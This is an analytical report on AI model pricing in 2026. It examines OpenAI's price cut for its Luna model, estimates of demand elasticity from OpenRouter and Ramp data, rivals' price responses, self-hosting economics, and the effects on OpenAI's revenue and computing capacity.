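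The flat period in spending may also have been short. Between early January and the week of 16 November, spending rose 7.6-fold and token usage 44-fold. OpenRouter's annual report, which runs to late November, gives increases of 8.4-fold and 52-fold. If both comparisons start from the same week, spending grew by about a tenth in the second half of November. EconoTimes had earlier reported that paid usage rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, which would mean about 9% more spending. Neither the four-week plateau nor the week or two of growth is long enough to establish a trend in spending.

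### Agents, better models and cheaper choices

The average price falls when sellers cut their prices, but also when customers buy a larger share of cheaper tokens. All of these market-wide readings attribute the fall to price cuts alone.

Agents have a particularly large effect on measured elasticity because they both raise the token count and lower the average price. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. Suppose a customer buys 10 million uncached tokens a day for $10, then adds an agent that rereads 90 million cached tokens a day for $11.25. The customer now uses ten times as many tokens at an average price 79% lower. The elasticity formula gives 1.49, even though no seller has changed a price.

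The average cost of a million tokens used by agents fell from $1.00 in the week of 5 January to $0.12 in the week of 9 November, according to OpenRouter. The average for tokens used by people fell less, from $0.82 to $0.41. Borri and colleagues, who had access to OpenRouter's records up to April, linked the falling cost of agent tokens to more caching and to customers sending agents' requests to cheaper models.

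The growth of open-weight models also lowered the average price. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that about 80% of OpenRouter's volume went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models costing $5 or more. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% to about 75%, but closed models still account for nearly three quarters of spending, so a token from a closed model costs roughly nine times as much as one from an open-weight model. At that ratio, the shift to open-weight models would have cut the average price by around half even if every model's price had stayed the same. Many agents run on open-weight models, so this effect overlaps with the effect of agents and the two can't simply be added together.

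Customers who switch to a cheaper model are often responding to a price gap between models, not to a general fall in prices.

Usage would have grown even without cheaper tokens, because models improved and could do new work. The next table adjusts the 52-fold rise for that growth, using the same method as for Luna.

| Growth at January's average price | Rise due to lower prices | Elasticity |
|---:|---:|---:|
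| None | 52 times | 2.17 |
| 3 times | 17 times | 1.56 |
| 8.4 times | 6.2 times | 1.00 |
| 20 times | 2.6 times | 0.52 |

Spending grew 8.4-fold, so the elasticity is above 1 only if usage would otherwise have grown by less than that. It's quite possible that usage would have grown faster. OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), to 5.4 trillion in early December 2025. At that average pace, usage would have grown about 20-fold between early January and late November 2026. Falling token prices can't explain most of the growth from February 2024 to December 2025, because the average price customers paid hardly changed for much of that period.

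Growth usually slows as a platform gets bigger, though, and some of OpenRouter's early growth came from customers who already bought AI elsewhere. The table also treats the whole 84% fall as a price cut. If half of that fall, in logarithmic terms, came from a change in the mix of tokens, every elasticity in the table would double. These errors push the estimates in both directions and are so large that it's impossible to tell from OpenRouter's totals whether the market's elasticity is above or below 1.

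"Growth at the same price" is also hard to define when models keep improving. If a customer still pays $1 per million tokens but the model finishes twice as many tasks with them, the customer pays half as much per task. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, even as the average price paid stayed level in 2025. An economist who counts better performance as a price cut will attribute much more of the growth to price. For OpenAI's decision about Luna, the price per token, unadjusted for performance, is the more useful measure because the company cut the price of a model whose abilities stayed much the same.

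### Company spending beyond OpenRouter

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Its paid figures also leave out subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies and customers who connect their own API accounts. A customer who outgrows OpenRouter and signs a contract with OpenAI would disappear from the data even if they spent more.

Ramp, the corporate-card company, publishes an index of its business customers' AI use. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that these customers' token use rose 85-fold and their spending 29-fold between January 2025 and November 2026. Over a shorter period, tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. The pattern is broadly the same among OpenRouter's customers, with both usage and spending growing a great deal, but usage growing much faster.

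Tunguz calculated that token use on Ramp rose 4.3% for each 1% fall in price, an elasticity of 4.3. That estimate uses a 43% fall in Ramp's published average price. But if tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending only 4.7-fold, spending per token fell by 58%, and the elasticity is 2.8. For OpenRouter, Tunguz gave an elasticity of 6.8, based on a separate tracker that shows spending up 21-fold. OpenRouter's own report shows a far smaller rise in spending, so 6.8 is probably much too high.

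Even the 2.8 figure mixes the response to price with other changes. As Tunguz noted, Ramp's average price reflects moves to cheaper models and discounts on cached tokens as well as price cuts. Ramp's customers were also adopting agents and better models over these months. The data are stronger evidence that companies kept spending more on AI than that lower prices caused the increase.

Corporate-card data also exclude many of the largest purchases. Tunguz wrote that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through direct enterprise deals and cloud marketplaces, which Ramp's index doesn't cover. Anthropic's revenue rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Spending could therefore plateau on OpenRouter while growing rapidly elsewhere, but Anthropic's figures stop in June, several months before the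 OpenRouter plateau began.

Tunguz saw evidence of elastic demand in Anthropic's results too. After Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of completing a task in November 2025, Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132%. But Opus 4.5 was also more capable, and it arrived just before agents overtook people as OpenRouter's main users of tokens. Anthropic's sales might have risen sharply even if the cost per task had not fallen.

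GPU rental prices give a rough check on the Jevons paradox in its strict sense, which concerns how much computing is used rather than how much is spent on it. Specialised cloud companies charged 48% more for GPU rentals than a year earlier, according to Tunguz, and one of them, CoreWeave, raised prices by 30% to 50% when leases came up for renewal. Demand for computing evidently grew faster than supply, even though companies were building many new data centres. If more efficient models had reduced the total need for computing, rents should have fallen. Higher rents don't show how much of the demand came from cheaper tokens, since companies also rent GPUs to train models and to run agents that they would have wanted at the old token prices.

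## How competitors responded

In the four months after the Luna price cut, Anthropic and Moonshot released cheaper models and Google ran temporary discounts, while DeepSeek raised its prices. None of them is known to have said it was responding to OpenAI. The evidence for a response is the timing, reporters' interpretations and several prices that match OpenAI's exactly.

The table gives prices in dollars per million input and output tokens. The last column shows the best public evidence that a rival was reacting to OpenAI.

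| Date (2026) | Model | Price | Earlier or planned price | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | Opus 4.8: $5 / $25 | None, came before the cut |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | Due to rise to $3 / $15 | Timing |
| 17 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, on two platforms | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 | OpenAI's own model |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, list price | $4 / $20 | $5 / $30 | OpenAI's own model |
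| By 22 September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 from January | Timing |
| By 22 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 / $0.60 | V4 Flash: $0.14 / $0.28 | None, price rose |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Opus 5: $5 / $25 | Reporters |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-5.6 Luna: $0.20 / $1.20 | OpenAI's own model |
| September or October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 | Timing, same price |
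| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | Kimi K3: $3 / $15 | Timing, same price |
| About 10 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Fable 5.1: $10 / $50 | Timing |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 | OpenAI's own model |
| 1 December | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 | None, price rose |

### OpenAI's further cuts

OpenAI left its flagship, Sol, at full price in July but discounted it within three weeks. On 17 August, it began a half-price promotion on OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway. Four days later, it cut Sol's list price to exactly 20% below that of Claude Opus 5 for both input and output.

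On 22 September OpenAI replaced both models with cheaper successors. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI said these prices were permanent, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026). If GPT-6 Luna used the same number of tokens as Luna, the million customer-service messages would cost $200, compared with $2,200 at Luna's launch and $440 after the July cut.

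A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the same input and output prices but halved the cached price to $0.10. Woolf noted that this matched Anthropic's new ratio, in which rereading a token costs 5% as much as reading it for the first time.

### Anthropic

Opus 5 is the weakest example of a response, although Ars Technica grouped it with the Luna cut in its account of the price war. Anthropic released it six days before OpenAI cut Luna's price, and it was "half the price" only compared with the flagship, Fable 5. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* that every Opus model since 4.5 had cost $5 and $25. On 1 August, Axios (2026) still called Anthropic "the clearest holdout" from the price war in *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*.

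Anthropic made its decision on Sonnet 5 nine days after that. It had launched the model on 30 June at $2 for input and $10 for output, and planned to raise the prices to $3 and $15 after 31 August. On 10 August it made the lower prices permanent. OpenAI's cut to Terra is more relevant here than its cut to Luna, because Terra and Sonnet are both mid-priced models. Terra now cost $2 for input, so Sonnet's input price would have been 50% higher than Terra's if Anthropic had raised it as planned.

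Anthropic had another reason to keep the introductory price. Sonnet 5 splits text into more tokens than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) found that an English document took 2,356 tokens in Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 in Sonnet 5. At $2 per million input tokens, Sonnet 5 could read the document for about 5% less than Sonnet 4.6. At $3 it would have cost 42% more, so for English text, keeping the introductory price mostly avoided an increase. The saving was larger for Python code, at about 15%, and reached a third for Mandarin, where the token count hardly changed.

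Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, with input and output prices 20% lower than those of Opus 5. The price of cached input fell from $0.50 to $0.20 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic said typical work would cost about 40% less, partly because the model needs fewer tokens.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour after Anthropic announced Opus 5.5. Both companies said they were passing on efficiency savings, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). 董, in *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战*, gave other motives for the lower prices: pressure from Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's plan to go public and OpenAI's wish to revive growth after a slow start to the year.

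An hour is too short for either company to have set its prices in response to the other's, but each could have been acting on what it expected the other to do. Bloomberg Law reported in June that OpenAI was considering price cuts in anticipation of cuts by Anthropic. Opus 5.5 also cost the same as OpenAI had been charging for GPT-5.6 Sol since August, so Anthropic had a month to react to that price.

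The best evidence of a direct response is the price of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. On 22 September its predecessor cost ten times as much as GPT-6 Luna, and Willison wondered whether Haiku could become competitive again. Within about a month, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 at exactly Luna's price, 90% below its predecessor's. Meta then launched its own small model, Muse Ember, in November at the same $0.10 and $0.50. Three companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have set the same two prices by looking only at their own costs.

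Haiku matches GPT-6 Luna's prices only for shorter prompts. Its prices rise fivefold for requests of more than 100,000 input tokens, while Luna's don't change until 272,000. Running an agent with 150,000 tokens of context therefore costs five times as much per token with Haiku.

Haiku also uses more tokens. In tests by Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced, the three models had quite different costs at the same setting for reasoning effort:

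| Model, at "xhigh" effort | Cost per task | Intelligence Index score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | About 23.5 |
| Muse Ember | $0.12 | About 34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.25 | About 34.5 |

Luna, Haiku and Muse Ember had the same list price, but Haiku cost 2.5 times as much per task as Luna and scored much higher. Muse Ember scored almost as high as Haiku at half the cost per task.

### Google

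Google's first discount was on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fast, fairly cheap model. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists it at $0.75 and $3.75 until 31 December 2026 and at twice that from January, which is what Google already charged for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Even at this temporary half price, the model cost more than three times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna.

Google introduced Argon, one of its two Gemini 4 flagships, in October and opened the more capable Carbon to API customers on 10 November. Each cost $2 and $10, the same as GPT-6 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) presented Carbon's price as undercutting Anthropic, not OpenAI.

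Google doubled the prices of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon on 1 December, as it had warned from the start. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the models now cost $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. The price of cached input also doubled, from $0.10 to $0.20. On Google Cloud, the earlier discount had been a credit for half of what customers spent, so their costs doubled even though the standard price didn't change.

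Google didn't try to match the prices of the cheapest models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the least expensive model in its new family, costs $1.50 and $7.50, or 15 times as much as GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5. Google also plans to start charging in January for storing Hydrogen's cached tokens.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

The Chinese company DeepSeek announced a "significant increase" in prices for programmers in early August, about a week after the Luna cut, according to an AFP report in B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026). Chinese competition is nevertheless the usual explanation for the American cuts.

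By 22 September, Franzen's comparison of market prices listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output off-peak, and twice that at peak times. Output cost more than twice as much as it had on the original V4 Flash off-peak, and more than four times as much at peak times. The higher peak price suggests that DeepSeek had enough customers but too little computing capacity.

DeepSeek's price increase and OpenAI's September cut made Luna cheaper than DeepSeek's small model for the customer-service job. In July, the job had cost less than half as much with DeepSeek's model as with Luna. In late September, it cost $270 off-peak with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and $200 with GPT-6 Luna. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was by then priced at DeepSeek's old rates of $0.14 and $0.28, at which the job would have cost $196.

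Moonshot lowered its prices by a third. Its Kimi K3 model cost $3 and $15 in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October at $2 and $10, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. In Moonshot's own tests, the new model performed roughly as well as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it was competing for more demanding work than Luna does.

### Is Luna cheaper than GLM 5.3?

In September, Friar compared Luna with GLM 5.3, a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Hu quotes her as saying that Luna was cheaper to deploy than GLM 5.3 "on a cloud layer". She seems to have meant buying access to GLM from a company that hosts it, rather than running it on one's own chips.

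She was right about list prices by a wide margin. The next table shows what the million customer-service messages would cost at the prices in Franzen's comparison of 22 September, two weeks after her talk. GPT-5.6 Luna's price had not changed since July.

| Model and seller | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2,280 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $540 |
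| GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI | $0.20 | $1.20 | $440 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $270 |

GLM-5.3 cost about five times as much as Luna. Other companies can host GLM, and some may have charged less than Z.ai. But to match Luna, a host would have had to charge 86% less than Z.ai for input and 73% less for output, which seems unlikely. After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, seven companies were soon selling access through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. This may be partly because Kimi's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

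Friar's claim holds for GLM 5.3 but not for Chinese open-weight models in general. Even after DeepSeek raised its price, V4.1 Flash was 39% cheaper than Luna for this job outside peak hours.

Luna's price advantage also depends on how many tokens each model uses per task. For work with this mix of input and output, Luna stays cheaper than GLM unless it uses more than about five times as many tokens. GLM doesn't appear to be especially economical with tokens. In October, Artificial Analysis spent $2,503 running its benchmark on GLM-5.3 and $2,407 on Gemini 4 Argon, although GLM's list prices were 30% lower than Argon's for input and 56% lower for output. GLM probably needed many more tokens for the same tests.

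Luna could still cost more than GLM if it failed often. If GLM completes a task at the first attempt and Luna only at the third, Luna's three attempts cost about 58% as much as GLM's one. Luna is therefore still cheaper when software can check the answers automatically. But if an employee has to find the two failures, a few minutes of their time will cost far more than the tokens.

### Running a model on one's own chips

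A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays for chips and electricity, not tokens, so its cost per token depends on how fully it uses the chips.

Renting a server with eight chips costs $11,520 for a 30-day month, however much work it does, at the $2 per chip-hour Erdil assumes for Nvidia's H100. In the customer-service mix, the same money buys about 6 billion tokens of GLM-5.3 from Z.ai or 31 billion tokens of Luna. If the server can run GLM, a company with 10 billion tokens of work a month for it would pay less by self-hosting than by buying from Z.ai, but Luna would be cheaper than either.

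To beat Luna's price, the server would have to process around 12,000 tokens a second around the clock, or about 36,000 a second if the work arrived only during an eight-hour working day. Few companies have that much steady work. Before the July cut, at Luna's launch price, the same server would have paid for itself at a fifth of the volume.

Companies that already own suitable chips pay little more than the price of electricity for each additional token, because their hardware costs the same whether or not they use it. AFP's report describes a bar in Beijing that runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on two Nvidia workstations and lets customers use it free. The owner pays DeepSeek nothing, so an increase in its API prices doesn't raise his costs.

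Some companies also self-host to keep confidential data on their own machines, and may do so even when Luna is cheaper.

### A price war at some levels

Reporters were using the term "price war" by the start of August. Axios described a "full-scale" one, citing Luna and new models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. In the AFP report on 10 August, before most of the cuts, the technology analyst Jack Gold was more cautious: "I hesitate to say it's a price war because we're not quite there yet."

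By late September, Woolf saw "a clear tit-for-tat" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's Kharazian told Nolan that the companies were competing both by releasing cheaper models and by cutting the prices of their most expensive ones. Willison disagreed that the price war had reached the most expensive models. The two companies' flagships, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and he wrote that the price war was affecting "the next tier of models below that".

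List prices support Willison's view, but they leave out the cached tokens that make up most of an agent's input. On 1 September Anthropic had cut its flagship's price for cached tokens by 75%, from $1 to $0.25, and left the other two prices unchanged. The next table shows the effect on the cost of one step by the agent described earlier, which rereads 100,000 cached tokens, reads and stores 1,000 new ones and writes 500.

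| Models compared | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch → GPT-6 Luna | 1.43¢ | 0.14¢ | −90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at launch → GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.13¢ | 1.75¢ | −75% |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | 13.75¢ | 6.25¢ | −55% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 6.88¢ | 3.50¢ | −49% |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.75¢ | 7.00¢ | −49% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November → December | 1.70¢ | 3.40¢ | +100% |

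For agents, Anthropic's flagship therefore already cost less than half as much as OpenAI's, even though their list prices were identical. Woolf estimated a larger saving from Anthropic's cut, 70% to 75%, because he assumed that cached tokens account for nearly the whole bill.

In November both companies also lowered the list prices of their flagship models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and about a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price and cut its cached input price from $1 to $0.40. Willison called this "great news for longer running agentic sessions".

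Kharazian was therefore right that competition had reached the top models, but the cuts there were much smaller. Since July, the list prices of small models from OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by at least 90%, and those of their flagships by 20%. Buyers who always wanted OpenAI's best model were paying more per token in December, when it was GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, than in July, when it was GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30. Astra is more capable, however, and customers who were happy with Sol's level of performance could get it for much less.

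The difference makes sense if small models are easier to replace. Several companies sell one that can sort documents or answer routine messages, so a customer has little reason to pay extra. Fewer companies can match the best models on hard problems, and a customer may accept a higher price to avoid mistakes.

Matching prices are good evidence that the companies watched each other, but they don't prove that any of them sacrificed profit. Efficiency gains could have paid for much of the reductions. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. Companies also like round numbers, and Anthropic usually charges five times as much for output as for input, so some matches would occur by chance. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models with a ratio of six to one, then adopted Anthropic's five to one when it cut Sol's price in August and kept that ratio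 for GPT-6.

Google's price increase in December is more consistent with competition for particular customers than with an all-out price war. Google attracted developers at half price, then doubled its rates to match Anthropic's. Argon may still be cheaper to use. At the doubled rates, running Artificial Analysis's benchmark on it would cost about $4,800, compared with $8,708 for Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting.

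## What the cut did to OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the quarter in which it cut Luna's price, then stopped growing in the autumn. These changes don't show how the cut affected revenue, because OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's revenue and Luna is probably a small part of its business. Unless Luna also became 80% cheaper to run, OpenAI now earns less than before from each chip that serves the model at list price.

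### From Luna's price to company revenue

OpenAI's income from each Luna token sold through the API fell by 80% as soon as the cut took effect on 30 July, while any gain depended on later growth in usage. If paid usage then rose tenfold, Luna's revenue at list price doubled, but part of that replaced revenue from OpenAI's other sales. The next table shows figures for an invented month, in millions of dollars.

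| Source of revenue | Without the cut | With the cut | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Luna, through the API | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| Terra and Sol, through the API | 500 | 440 | −60 |
| Subscription fees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Extra credits bought by subscribers | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Sol, bought by customers who came for Luna | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Total | 1,650 | 1,700 | +50 |

OpenAI's total revenue rose by only half of Luna's gain because Terra and Sol lost $60 million. If they had lost $120 million, total revenue would not have risen.

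OpenAI loses a lot of revenue when customers switch to Luna from a more expensive model. For every customer-service job that moves from Terra to Luna, OpenAI needs nine new Luna jobs of the same size to make up the difference.

Subscription fees didn't change, so the lower credit rates in Codex bring in money only if they persuade people to subscribe or to stay.

The most valuable customers are those who come for Luna and later buy something more expensive, but their effect on revenue takes the longest to appear. Replit's Free Mode may be an example, since it sends tasks that are too hard for Luna to another model. If that model is Sol, offering Luna also leads to sales of the more expensive Sol.

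### Revenue before and after the cut

Many of the public figures for OpenAI's 2026 revenue are "annualized", which means they are recent sales projected over a whole year. The next table combines those figures with reported quarterly revenue multiplied by four.

| Period | Reported figure | Annual rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Start of 2026 | Annualized revenue | $20 billion |
| April–June | $6.7 billion for the quarter | $27 billion |
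| July–September | $10 billion for the quarter | $40 billion |
| September | Annualized revenue | Almost $50 billion |
| End of November | Annualized revenue | About $50 billion |

Friar reported in September that enterprise revenue grew 32% and overall annualized revenue grew 20% from June to July, but almost all of that growth came before the cut, so it can't show the cut's effect. According to Hu, enterprise and consumer sales were about equal by the middle of the year, which implies that consumer revenue grew only about 8%.

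OpenAI later said that its annualized enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter. If the 32% was the first month of that doubling, enterprise revenue grew 1.52-fold over August and September, or about 23% a month. Percentage growth was therefore slower after the cut than before it, although the monthly increase in dollars stayed about the same or rose slightly, and there is no sign of a jump in August.

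According to the newsletter writer Parekh, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, nearly as fast as OpenAI's, though Anthropic didn't cut any model's price by 80% until near the end of the third quarter at the earliest. So strong demand for AI in general, rather than the price cut, could explain most of OpenAI's growth. But the comparison is rough, because Anthropic also cut some prices in those months and lost customers to OpenAI.

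Press accounts differ on how much the price cuts contributed to the quarter's revenue growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" alongside new models and a greater focus on agents. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and enterprise products. 龙 adds that API revenue rose partly because of image models, whose sales Luna's price does not explain.

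### Why company revenue can't isolate Luna

Luna is so cheap that even very heavy usage adds little to OpenAI's revenue. In mid-September, when it was the most used model on OpenRouter, customers there sent it about 2.5 trillion tokens a day. At 37 cents per million tokens, the average for the customer-service job, that usage was worth about $330 million a year, or 0.7% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

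OpenAI also sells Luna outside OpenRouter. If it sold ten times as much elsewhere as on OpenRouter, Luna would have brought in about $3.7 billion a year. If that was double the July figure, Luna would account for about 8% of the rise in annualized revenue between the second quarter and September. A new flagship, a large contract or a good month for subscriptions could easily hide an effect of that size.

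Accounting differences also complicate the revenue figures. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains why investors heard two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue in September, $70 billion and $50 billion. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. It had raised its figure to $70 billion to make it comparable with Anthropic's.

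Amazon sells Luna through its cloud service, so a customer who switches to buying directly from OpenAI may raise OpenAI's revenue without using more tokens.

### The dispute over stalled growth

On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the report relied on unnamed sources, who put at least part of the blame on a poor reception for GPT-6.2. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November.

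The target looks consistent with an earlier forecast. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). If OpenAI calculated that forecast the same way as the $50 billion, steady growth would have taken it to about $63 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that.

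In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the company was still in the early stages of realizing AI's economic potential. Friar gave a figure for advertising at an event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion before the holiday period and reached $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday.

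OpenAI's reply supports its claim that the business is growing more diverse, but doesn't contradict the report about October and November. Enterprise revenue doubled over a period that ended in September, when the reported plateau began. An extra $1 billion from advertising would add only 2% to the total, and might not outlast the holiday shopping season.

The GPT-6.2 explanation is incomplete, though. OpenAI released the flagship version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers' reaction to it can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

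Lower prices may have contributed to the plateau in OpenAI's revenue. GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol had since August, so a customer who switched and used the same number of tokens would have paid OpenAI half as much. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that insiders attributed the plateau to customers not increasing their spending. Spending on OpenRouter was also roughly flat in the four weeks to mid-November, although customers bought 39% more tokens. Usage of OpenAI's models may well have kept rising while its revenue did not. But API prices can't explain weak spending by consumers, most of whom pay a fixed subscription or nothing.

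Annualized revenue is an imprecise measure. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection, based on recent usage, of what customers will use over a year. That projection would fall on the day of a price cut and recover as usage grew, so it is particularly unreliable in the weeks before and after a cut.

### Discounts for Replit, Rippling and others

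Large customers often don't pay list prices. Parekh, drawing on reporting by The Information, describes several deals in which OpenAI offered discounts to compete with Anthropic.

Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI after getting more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. It had planned to stay with Anthropic, which refused to extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. Replit changed its code in a few hours and switched its products over in a few days.

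Rippling, which makes human resources software, was looking to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper. In May, its engineers used Anthropic's models for 57% of their AI coding work and OpenAI's for 16%. By October, OpenAI's share had risen to 52% and Anthropic's had fallen to 18%. Since Rippling was paying less for similar work, Anthropic probably lost more revenue than OpenAI gained.

Other deals brought in less money, at least at first. A US bank doubled its ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same $40,000 or so a year, or less than $7 per account per month. The bank had begun to move some work to Claude, and the deal gave it a reason to stay. The start-up Atomicwork was training new engineers on Codex using free credits. It expected to spend almost $300,000 on Codex this year, up from almost nothing, but about $2 million on Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI offered the education company DataCamp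 40% off its models if it also replaced Anthropic's tool with Codex.

These cases are good evidence that lower prices can win business from Anthropic, but weak evidence about Luna. None of these customers is known to have switched because of Luna, and much of the work was coding, for which many companies want a stronger model.

A discount also affects revenue differently for new and existing customers. If OpenAI takes 30% off for a customer it already has, usage must rise by 43% to keep revenue the same. When it wins a customer from Anthropic, all the revenue is new, even at a discount. But customers who can leave Anthropic within days can leave OpenAI just as fast. Parekh argues that companies that resell AI models inside their own apps, as Replit does, are the most price-sensitive buyers, because their profit is the gap between what users pay them and what they pay for tokens.

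Anthropic could probably afford to cut its prices in response. It has told partners that its gross margin on existing models is around 75%. If that margin applied to Replit, Anthropic could have matched a 30% discount and kept a margin of about 64%. OpenAI, by contrast, has projected computing costs well above its revenue this year.

### More tokens on a limited number of chips

Serving ten times the usage takes ten times as many chips unless each chip does more work. The next table shows how many chips Luna would need under different assumptions about efficiency, and the revenue per chip at list prices if the mix of tokens stayed the same.

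| Reduction in computing per token | Chips needed for tenfold usage | Revenue per chip, compared with before the cut |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 times | 20% |
| 30% | 7 times | 29% |
| 65% | 3.5 times | 57% |
| 80% | 2 times | 100% |

The 30% figure includes only OpenAI's published savings, and the 65% figure adds the unconfirmed savings reported in June. Revenue per chip doesn't depend on how much usage grew. If Luna's usage had risen a hundredfold, OpenAI would have needed ten times as many chips as the table shows, and revenue per chip would have been the same.

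Lower revenue per chip matters little if the chips would otherwise sit idle. But when every chip is busy, running Luna uses chips that could run Sol.

OpenAI hasn't published how much chip time Sol needs per token compared with Luna. If Sol needs ten times as much, an hour of chip time earned half as much from Sol as from Luna at launch, when Sol's price per token was five times Luna's. After the July cut, Sol's price was 25 times Luna's, so the same hour earned 2.5 times as much from Sol. On that assumption, a company short of chips would have preferred to sell Luna in early July and Sol in August. Whatever the real ratio is, the cut reduced Luna's revenue per hour of chip time, relative to Sol's, to a fifth of what it had been.

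In January, Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", according to ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, or around $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. Friar believed that more computing would have brought faster growth, but revenue growth could also have driven the increase in computing, since a company with more revenue can pay for more chips.

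In her July essay for OpenAI, she puts more weight on efficiency. She argues that cheaper models make more work worth doing, and that efficiency gains let the company support more of that work "with the same infrastructure". She also says that companies must plan AI infrastructure years before they need it. Chips ordered in August would therefore have come too late for customers who had just discovered Luna, so OpenAI had to serve them with spare capacity, chips already on the way, or more efficient use of the chips it had.

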